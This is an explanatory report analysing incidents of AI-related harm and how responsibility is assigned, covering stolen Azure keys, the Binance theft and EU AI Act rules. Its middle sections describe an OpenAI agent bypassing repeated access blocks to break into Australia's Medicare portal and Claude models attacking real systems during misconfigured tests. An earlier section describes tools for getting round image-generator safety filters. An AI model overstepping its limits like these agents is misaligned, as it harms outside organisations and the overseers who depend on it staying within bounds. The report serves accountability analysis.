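Anthropic could cut off the August 2025 extortionist by banning the accounts involved. That is harder when an offender uses stolen access, because the requests appear to come from a paying customer, and closing the account cuts off that customer too. In these hybrid cases, the theft and the misuse can hurt different people.

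### Keys stolen from Azure customers

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and generated thousands of harmful images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. These are allegations in a lawsuit, not a court's findings.

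Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into three kinds of member. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made the images. A user could therefore buy access without knowing how to steal a key, and the sellers included detailed instructions for producing harmful content.

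How the group got the keys is only partly clear. Microsoft says in its public account that members collected credentials that customers had left publicly exposed, but in its complaint, dated the same day, it says it does not know exactly how they obtained all of them. Both statements can be true if some keys came from elsewhere. Programmers sometimes publish code with a working key still in it, and LiteLLM made a similar mistake with its master key in 2026.

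Microsoft lets only approved customers use the service, but anyone with a customer's key can use it under that customer's approval. The thieves therefore never had to explain who they were or what they wanted. They also had tools for getting round the filters that block sexual and hateful pictures. The case combines a compromise of customers' accounts, an attack on Microsoft's safeguards and misuse of an image generator.

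Microsoft is suing seven unnamed users. It alleges that four of them made abusive images of celebrities, while the other three used the stolen access but did not appear to make anything that broke its rules. Those three cost the key owners and Microsoft money, but probably harmed no one else.

### Key owners, Microsoft and the people in the pictures

The owners of the keys paid for images that other people generated. Microsoft alleges that the group knew it would drain the owners' account balances and intended to. Microsoft does not give a total for these losses or say whether it refunded them.

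The owner of a stolen key could also come under suspicion. When Microsoft confirms that an account is generating prohibited content, it normally emails the customer to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend the account if the abuse is severe or continues. When a thief is using the key, the victim gets that email. Microsoft does not describe suspending any of these customers, but a small company that depended on the service could lose more from a suspension than from the stolen credit.

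Microsoft lost computing time and spent months investigating. It also complains of damage to its reputation, because the images carried hidden data that named Microsoft as their source. The sums in the complaint are a poor guide to these losses. Microsoft puts its costs at "well over" $5,000, the threshold for a claim under US computer fraud law. It also asks for the option of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its protections, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It claims the same again for the supply of the tools. Congress set those rates, so they do not measure the losses the group caused.

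The people in the pictures had the least control over what happened, because they had no key to protect or account to close. Microsoft describes sexual and misogynist images of celebrities made without their consent. Such images can lead to harassment and loss of reputation, as some of Grok's targets experienced. The group's tools could also replace the hidden data that marked a picture as AI-generated, which would make a fake harder to expose.

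Microsoft kept the celebrities' names, the pictures and the prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading the material further. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how many people the group targeted or how widely the images circulated. None of the celebrities is a party to the case, and any damages would go to Microsoft. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the suit under trademark law.

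The lawsuit also brought harm to Microsoft's lawyers. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people in the group's online channels posted the lawyers' names, personal information and, in some cases, photographs.

### What the lawsuit achieved

Microsoft filed the case in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the judge allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft reports that members then began to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender of one email claimed that a single access service had more than 3,500 users, but was apparently trying to shift the blame, so the figure is not reliable.

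On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the matter to police in the United States and abroad.

At that stage the case had disrupted the group but had not compensated anybody. Even if Microsoft won damages, it would have trouble collecting them in Iran. The lawsuit also came too late to prevent the images, because the court issued its order about five months after Microsoft's discovery.

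Microsoft helped the key owners more by cancelling and replacing their keys. It argues that the group would otherwise have kept using them after September 2024, and it expects the group to start again if it gets new ones. Microsoft had already found what appeared to be stolen Google keys in one defendant's version of the tools, so another company's customer could be the next to pay for the group's use.

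### Five months of preparation at Binance

The second case involved far more money: on 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation blames North Korea, which denies involvement.

In its initial report, Binance (2026) describes a campaign that began in June. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the later steps:

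- June. An engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets searched online for a popular AI coding tool. To install it, he downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
- September. Someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site. After several interviews with a company that did not exist, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
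- 20 October. The attackers used the second engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- 29 October. They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets.

The theft took about four hours. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent the attackers 233 million units of the currency XRP. The attackers also took two other currencies before an internal alert reached Binance's staff, and 18,270 bitcoin afterwards.

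Binance suspended withdrawals, but that did not stop the theft. The attackers had used a feature of the Ethereum network to give their own program permission to move money out of a Binance wallet. That permission was recorded on Ethereum, so it remained valid after Binance switched off its own systems. Binance had split control of the wallet among several parties for security, so there was no single key that could cancel the permission quickly. Its staff had to devise a special procedure, and they finished at 00:10.

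### What is known about the AI tool

Public accounts describe the AI tool's role only briefly. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Constantin reports that the attackers used the tooling with the second engineer's computer to gain control of the two developers' systems. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, describes it as "part of reaching" those two computers.

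Neither Constantin nor Segal identifies the tool or explains what it did. It might have been an agent that could run commands on colleagues' machines, or an assistant that told the attackers where to find a password. These would be very different security failures, and a company would need to know which one occurred to learn from the case.

The missing details also affect how to classify the case. If the attackers altered the tool or planted instructions for it to follow, the tool itself was compromised. If they only gave it commands from the engineer's computer, it may have worked as Binance built it, and what they compromised was the engineer's access. The second possibility is closer to the Azure case. Binance's word "compromised" suggests the first, but companies often use it for anything an intruder has used.

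Some of the press coverage gives AI a larger role than these facts support. Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but in her own account of the steps, the tool led only to two developers' systems. The attackers reached the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials. Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who let AI write their software. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June, but a fake copy of an ordinary installer infected his computer. Binance then replaced the computer, so the attackers had gained information but had to find another way in.

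Landymore also speculates that the attackers may have used AI to fabricate the personal photos and videos that a fake interviewer shared with the second engineer.

### Who bore the loss

Binance bore the loss, at least for the stolen money. On 30 October, its *Security Incident Update* promised to cover all losses from company money and from SAFU, its emergency fund for users. By the next day, Binance had replaced 98% of the missing tokens and was still buying the rest, which were harder to find on the market.

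| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stolen, according to Binance | $6.34 billion |
| Moved by the attackers, according to TRM Labs | $6.36 billion |
| Frozen or intercepted by 3 November | $2.85 billion |
| Binance's loss if it recovers everything frozen | About $3.5 billion |

EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports the estimate from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The estimate almost matches Binance's own figure, which is useful because Binance had an interest in how large the loss appeared. The last row is a best case because freezing stolen money stops the thief from moving it but does not return it. Binance also warns that the frozen amount may change with prices and further checks.

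Customers lost access to their money when Binance suspended withdrawals on the night of the theft. Binance restored withdrawals in stages. A week after the theft, it was still aiming to resume them for six currencies, including Litecoin, on 13 November (Smith, 2026, *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens*). On 26 November, four weeks after the theft, it announced that withdrawals were back, apart from interruptions on a few networks (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident*).

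Binance promised to cover the stolen funds, but that doesn't necessarily help someone who needed to pay a bill in early November, or who wanted to sell on another exchange and had to watch the price fall. These customers lost access to their money even though it was safe.

Many customers who could withdraw their money did so. By 2 November they had withdrawn a net $4.72 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026), whose headline gives a slightly lower figure. That is about three-quarters of the amount stolen. Customers did not lose money by moving it elsewhere, but an exchange without Binance's reserves might not have survived the theft and the withdrawals in the same week.

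The effect on the wider market is harder to judge. Thieves who sell stolen currency push its price down, while Binance's purchases of replacements would have pushed prices up. Cryptocurrency prices also move a lot in an ordinary week, so a rise or fall after 29 October would not by itself show the theft's effect.

### The but-for test

Binance lost billions of dollars, and an AI tool was involved. Whether the tool caused the loss depends on what "cause" means.

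Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Microsoft reasons this way when it says that the group would have kept using the stolen keys if the company had not replaced them. The earlier question of how much AI added to the August 2025 extortion was also a but-for question, but about an amount of damage instead of a single event.

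The AI tool was a but-for cause of the Binance theft only if the attackers would not have stolen the money without it. They might well have stolen it anyway. They already controlled the second engineer's computer and could perhaps have used it to send his colleagues an infected file. They were also patient, and after Binance shut them out in June, they came back in September by another route. If they had such an alternative in October, the AI tool was not a but-for cause.

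This conclusion is uncomfortable, because the attackers did use the tool. The same problem arises whenever something else would have produced the same result. Suppose Anna and Ben both throw stones at a window. Anna's stone breaks it, and Ben's flies through the hole a moment later. If Anna had not thrown, Ben's stone would have broken the window. By the but-for test, Anna did not cause the damage, even though her stone broke the window.

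One reply is to describe the damage more precisely. Without Anna, the window would have broken a moment later and in a different place, so she did cause this particular breakage. But by that standard, almost anything is a cause. A gust of wind that delayed her stone by a hundredth of a second would count, because without it the glass would have broken slightly earlier.

### Halpern and Pearl's account

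The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a different definition of "actual causation", meaning what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause such events. They start by listing the relevant facts and how each depends on the others. In the window example, these facts include who threw, whose stone hit the glass, and whether the glass broke.

They then repeat the but-for test, but the person doing it may hold some of the other facts as they really were, even if those facts would have changed. In the version Halpern published in 2015, an event is a cause if removing it also removes the outcome under some choice of facts to hold fixed. A further condition excludes details that make no difference, so the colour of Anna's coat does not become part of the cause.

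Ben's stone did not hit any glass. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Anna's throw, the window survives, so her throw was a cause. Ben's throw was not a cause, because Anna's stone still breaks the window without it, whichever of the real facts we hold fixed. This matches what the witnesses saw.

The same steps apply to Binance. Assume for the moment that the attackers needed the two developers' computers to carry out the theft, and that they would have used a spare route if the AI tool had been unavailable:

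| | AI tool used | Spare route used | Computers reached | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| But-for test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern and Pearl's test | No | No, held as it was | No | No |

In the second row, the attackers switch to the spare route and still get the money, so the AI tool fails the but-for test. In the third row, the spare route stays unused, as it did in reality, and the theft fails, so on this account the AI tool was an actual cause of the loss.

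The result depends on its assumptions, the first of which is reasonable but not certain. Constantin does not explain where the attackers got the credentials they used on 29 October. Binance suggested in its 30 October statement that they had got in through the laptop of an engineer who helps run its systems, and The Jerusalem Post reports that they used a third engineer's computer to take the money. Both accounts fit the idea that one of the two developers' machines was essential.

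Whether the AI tool was a cause also depends on what it did. Segal's phrase "part of reaching" means the attackers could also have used something else, such as a stolen password. If they needed both, the tool was a cause even under the simple but-for test. If either would have been enough, under Halpern's version the two together are the cause, and the tool is part of it. If the attackers used nothing the tool produced, it was not a cause.

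Critics point out that the test's result can depend on which facts are recorded. If we recorded only that Anna and Ben threw stones, and left out whose stone hit the glass, we could not use the test to tell them apart. An investigator needs to know the mechanism before the test is of much use. To apply it to the AI tool, Binance would have to publish what the attackers asked the tool to do and what happened next.

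With those reservations, the AI tool was probably an actual cause of the theft, but it is doubtful whether it was a but-for cause. An account of how the money was stolen should therefore include the tool, but should not count the $6.34 billion as damage that Binance would have avoided by not using AI.

### Causes in the Azure case

Both tests have a clear result for the owners of the Azure keys. If nobody had stolen the keys, nobody could have used them to spend the owners' credit.

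The situation of the people in the pictures is more like Binance's. Without the stolen keys, a user who wanted a sexual picture of a celebrity might have used keys from another provider or a different image generator. The celebrity might then have suffered similar harm, so the theft may fail the but-for test. But the user did not in fact go elsewhere, and if we hold that fixed, the picture would not have been made without the stolen access. The theft was therefore an actual cause of the pictures the group made, though better protection of keys might not have spared the people in them.

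In a third possible hybrid case, data from the Mercor breach reportedly helped outsiders reach Anthropic's Mythos model. To confirm this, an investigator would have to show what the outsiders learned from Mercor's files and that they used it to get in. Without that confirmation, unauthorised use of Mythos should not be counted as harm from the Mercor breach.

### What was new, and what would have stopped it

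Segal says the only new element in the Binance theft was the victim's own AI tool. He calls the theft the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's AI. The other steps, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, were familiar, and he says of them that "none of it required a model".

The claims are compatible, because a step can be new without being necessary. The first gives companies a reason to examine a risk they may have neglected. An attacker who controls an employee's computer may be able to direct every AI tool the employee can use, and a tool with access to many systems could save the attacker a lot of searching. The second is a reason not to concentrate on that risk. Segal also lists an over-broad permission to deploy software among the weaknesses, and a narrower one might have stopped the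 attackers however they had reached the developers' computers.

His second claim is about what the attack required, so the attackers may still have used AI for some of those steps. A model could have helped them write convincing messages or prepare the coding test. But people have run fake job interviews without AI, and these attackers had months to prepare.

Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but his main advice does not depend on his product. He thinks an engineer has little chance of spotting a good fake, because a genuine coding interview also involves downloading and running unfamiliar software. He recommends running such software on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. In September, this would probably have kept the malware away from the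 second engineer's files and credentials.

The attackers infected that engineer's computer about a month before they used the AI tool. If someone had reported the infection in that time, Binance could have replaced the machine, as it had in June. Segal notes that an employee in this position has a reason not to report the malware, because doing so means admitting to a job search. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report such malware, which would require very little of them.

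## Harm with no attacker: an OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Azure and Binance cases both began with someone trying to steal access, but here nobody had taken over the agent or told it to attack anything. The case therefore counts as a failure, the mechanism that contributed to 45% of the incidents in Hoffmann's random sample. Unlike the Arkansas care algorithm, which failed by getting people's hours of care wrong, the agent failed by breaking into the systems of an organisation that was not using it.

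### What the agent was looking for

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The agent struggled to find published figures. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

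The AI Incident Database describes the agent as bypassing repeated access blocks, so it had many signs that it should stop. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products.

The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. The portal holds statistics, and the government says it is separate from the systems that handle claims, payments and personal information.

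Accounts conflict on whether the agent obtained any credentials. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. In October, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI said the model had obtained credentials. OpenAI may have found more as its review went on, or the two statements may refer to different things. This matters because a password can give access to other systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, as of 24 September, the government had no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network.

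The portal was one of several sites that OpenAI's agents entered. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the June breach the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. Claude Code had helped someone break into nine Mexican government bodies months earlier, but a person was directing that attack.

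### Ninety-seven days

The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it in New York. The delay had four parts:

| What was holding up the news | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The warning had not reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
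| The government had not told the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it slightly earlier. In July, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported that an agent had broken out of a test environment and compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a US technology firm. That incident led OpenAI to search the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, which is how it found the breach. Services Australia had not noticed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without his company's email.

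Kwon said that OpenAI waited to send the email because it wanted to understand more of the facts. That reason has some merit, since a mistaken warning wastes a security team's time. But once staff at Services Australia had opened the email, they needed only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw. For the 29 days before that, OpenAI knew about a weakness that only Services Australia could fix. A criminal could have found it in the meantime, though there is no report that one did. Kwon now says it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

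The email itself caused further delay. OpenAI sent it to an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and described a "security vulnerability". The Guardian reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and began to investigate a "potential vulnerability". The text did make clear that this was an incident, because OpenAI's own agent had already exploited the flaw, but the email's label and address made it easy to treat as routine. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* quotes Kwon's explanation that people at OpenAI saw a technical situation and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

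The government was responsible for some of the delay after that. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, and that they did not help officials recognise a new kind of incident. It also found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". Services Australia helped to run the review, so the government was partly judging itself. The review's criticism of OpenAI is still credible, because OpenAI has admitted the same faults.

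These accounts include no findings from an independent regulator. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, has said that AI companies have shown some disregard for existing cybersecurity rules, but she was speaking generally, not ruling on the Medicare breach.

### Claude models outside their tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had connected the test environments to the internet by mistake, as EconoTimes also notes. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation. The models attacked real organisations as if they were practice targets. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, the kind of site from which LiteLLM's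 users downloaded malware.

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, rather than solely a result of the misconfiguration, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but its conclusion is easier to believe because it is unfavourable to them.

The models' instructions are a partial excuse. A good simulation looks realistic, so a model told it is in one has some reason to treat lifelike details as part of the exercise. That excuse weakens as evidence builds up that the setting is real, and a model should stop when it sees clear signs that real people are involved.

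OpenAI's agent was doing research, not a hacking exercise, so even that excuse does not apply. OpenAI also seems to have given it internet access deliberately, since its question about public spending required online research. Correct configuration would have confined all four of Anthropic's incidents to the tests. For the Australian task, OpenAI needed an agent that would use the internet but stop at a blocked page, or a monitor that would stop it.

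### An intrusion without an intruder

These cases do not fit a scheme that divides harm from AI systems into compromise and misuse. Nobody had altered, hijacked or stolen OpenAI's agent, and no user was trying to do damage. The portal was still compromised in the everyday sense. To Services Australia, the breach looked like any other, since an outsider had got into its server, read non-public files and left a file behind.

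Calling the case a failure describes what went wrong at OpenAI, but it is less useful to the portal's defenders. They must fix the same vulnerability and search the same logs whether the intruder was working for a thief or a researcher. They usually can't tell which at first, so they have to treat the intrusion as hostile until they know more. The developer is often the only party that can tell them, which is another reason for it to contact them quickly.

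### Accident, negligence or misaligned behaviour

OpenAI describes the breach as an accident. Kwon told the inquiry that agents can be used "in an accidental way, which is what happened here". It was an accident in the sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in. If that were the whole explanation, OpenAI would need to find the fault, fix it and apologise, and there would be little reason to punish anyone.

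But the word describes only the last step that led to the harm, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected about the Uber crash. It also suggests bad luck, but so many incidents probably have a common cause. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents.

Under negligence, the operator is to blame if it took less care than a careful company would have. OpenAI gave a model without its usual safeguards access to the live internet, and took almost eight weeks to find out what the model had done there. It has since blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and expanded its monitoring. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI defends itself by calling this "a new kind of cyber incident", but the government's review says that incidents of this nature "were warnings months ago". Records of what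 OpenAI's staff knew in June would help to settle whether the company was negligent.

There is a stronger case that the late warning was negligent. OpenAI knew by August, from the Hugging Face incident, that its agents could break into other organisations, so it could no longer claim to be surprised.

Services Australia may share some of the fault, though that does not make OpenAI any less responsible for what its agent did. The portal had a flaw that an outsider could exploit without an account or password, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". The breach did at least lead Services Australia to a flaw that a criminal might have found first. The review recommends that agencies use less old technology and put fewer systems on the internet, which would also protect them from criminals.

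Australia is considering making this kind of negligence a crime. The offence would apply to a company whose model engages in harmful conduct if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants AI company leaders to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the breach.

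The third description, misaligned behaviour, means that an AI system took actions its users did not intend. It explains the break-in itself better than the other two, because the agent kept looking for ways past each barrier it met. Cutting off internet access in one research environment does not remove that tendency from the model, which may act the same way wherever it has tools and a difficult task. To prevent this, developers have to train agents to report a missing figure instead of breaking in to get it, and test that they do.

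This description is much less useful for assigning blame, because nobody can fine a model or send it to prison. It can also make a company seem uninvolved. In its press release, the Australian government referred to "a rogue AI agent", but OpenAI trained that agent, chose its task and connected it to the internet.

A company can be negligent about a misaligned model without meaning any harm, so the case may involve misalignment, negligence and an accident all at once. Misalignment best explains how the agent got in, and negligence probably best explains why Australia did not hear about it for 83 days. Calling it an accident adds only that nobody intended it, which is relevant to punishment but does little to help prevent the next case.

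### The cost of finding out

OpenAI said in early October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. Most of that spending is unrelated to Australia.

The Australian government's costs are harder to estimate. Analysts at Services Australia worked overnight to check the flaw, a forensic investigation followed, and at least six government bodies took part in the review. Officials also spent time worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, according to the messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI has promised money for cyber defences and a local task force, but this would not reimburse the government for these costs.

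Earlier notice would not have saved all of this money, because Services Australia would have had to investigate anyway. But an investigation that starts three months late is usually harder, since systems may have changed and old logs may be gone. The delay also became a large part of the scandal, and Albanese criticised OpenAI for it as well as for the breach. According to the review, the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparations. A duty to report such incidents might shorten the next delay, but the recommendations Australia accepted in November set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

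### Trust in Medicare, and what patients do not know

Services Australia holds information on about 27.5 million people, according to ANAO, the national audit office. Few of them are likely to know the difference between a portal for Medicare statistics and the system that stores their claims, so the incident could harm people even if the agent never saw any patient data. Someone who hears that an AI has hacked Medicare could reasonably worry about their own records, and might become less willing to share information with the health service.

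There is not yet good evidence that the breach has made patients trust Medicare less. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, describes Medicare as a prized and trusted institution and says the breach fuelled concern about AI. He cites a survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. But the survey dates from August, before the public knew about the breach, and it covered AI, not Medicare. Repeating it could show whether opinion of AI has changed, but not whether trust in Medicare has fallen.

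Even then, OpenAI might not be the only cause, because Services Australia has its own record of delay. Between July 2019 and June 2025, it processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

No public account identifies a patient harmed by the breach. In November Albanese said the "clear indication" was that the agent had obtained no personal details. OpenAI could also check its records of what the agent did, which are better evidence than investigators usually have after a burglary.

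The public descriptions of the non-public files are general, so the files could include statistics that identify people without naming them. If only one person in a small town takes an expensive medicine, a figure for spending on it in that town may reveal their condition. Nobody has reported that the agent obtained figures like that. It is also unclear whether the agent obtained any credentials and, if it did, what they gave access to. Much less is public about the other government websites that OpenAI's agents entered. If one of those sites had held patients' records, the patients could have gone three months without knowing to protect themselves.

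## How European Union law divides responsibility

Australia has yet to settle when an AI company must report an incident like the Medicare breach. The European Union already has reporting deadlines for some incidents, as well as rules on preventing harm and on who pays for it. Most of these rules come from two laws passed in 2024. The AI Act requires companies to manage risks and report serious incidents to the authorities, who can fine companies that don't comply. The Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, even if the maker was not careless.

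### Serious incidents and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act does not sort cases into compromise, misuse and failure. Its definition of a serious incident begins with the damage. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which reproduces the act's definitions as amended in 2026, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

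- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A wrong dose can therefore be a serious incident whether an attacker altered the system or the system made an ordinary mistake.

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means using a system in a way its developer did not intend but could have expected, given how people behave. The misuse does not have to be malicious. The term covers a nurse who uses a tool designed for adults on a child, and it may also cover a fraudster. It excludes uses that nobody could reasonably have predicted, however harmful.

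### What counts as an indirect cause

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives several examples of indirect harm. In one, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the treatment harms the patient. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. A person may make the final decision in these cases, but the system's error still counts as a cause.

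The guidance uses a form of the but-for test. An incident caused the harm if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened, or probably would not have. Like the reply that Anna's stone caused one particular breakage, this wording focuses on the specific harm that occurred. A developer therefore can't easily escape the test by arguing that the patient would have come to some other harm later. The Commission keeps the test from being too broad by limiting it to cases where people used the system as intended or misused it in a foreseeable way.

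The reporting threshold for harm to health is fairly low. A stay in hospital can be enough, as can a psychological illness that stops someone from carrying on with daily life. The threshold for fundamental rights is much higher, because the Commission wants reports only of infringements that interfere with rights on a large scale. Its own example of the refused loan is hard to reconcile with this, since refusals would presumably have to affect many applicants before anyone had to report them.

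The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. On 26 September, the Commission published a draft for comment, according to its notice *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft shows how the Commission interprets the law, but a court could interpret it differently.

### Preventing harm and reporting it

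The AI Act's main safety duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The act uses the term "provider" for the company that puts such a system on the market, usually its developer.

Article 9 requires the developer to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give deployers the information they need.

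Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. It mentions data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It also requires a suitable level of accuracy, which covers some failures that involve no attacker.

When a serious incident happens anyway, the developer must report it as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets outer limits, counted from when the developer (or in some cases the deployer) learns of the incident:

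| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The rules allow a company's first report to be incomplete, so waiting for more facts would not excuse a late one. OpenAI gave that reason for taking 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. But the deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because they start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. A developer that rarely checks its logs may therefore have less to report than one that checks them every day.

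After reporting an incident, the developer has to investigate it and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Under the draft guidance, deployers should also inform the developer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm.

### Which duties apply now

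EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026. But a few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The main reasons the EU gave were that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

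| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting of serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, at least formally |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Risk management and cybersecurity for AI in sensitive areas | 2 December 2027 |
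| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty, and the amendments did not change that. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A developer could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027 at the earliest.

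For some products, the delay will also last beyond these dates. A developer that has already sold one unit of a system when the new duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A medical tool first sold in July 2028 could therefore avoid Article 15 for years, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

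### Pathways to harm in the code of practice

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Article 55 requires their developers to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. The reporting duty, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

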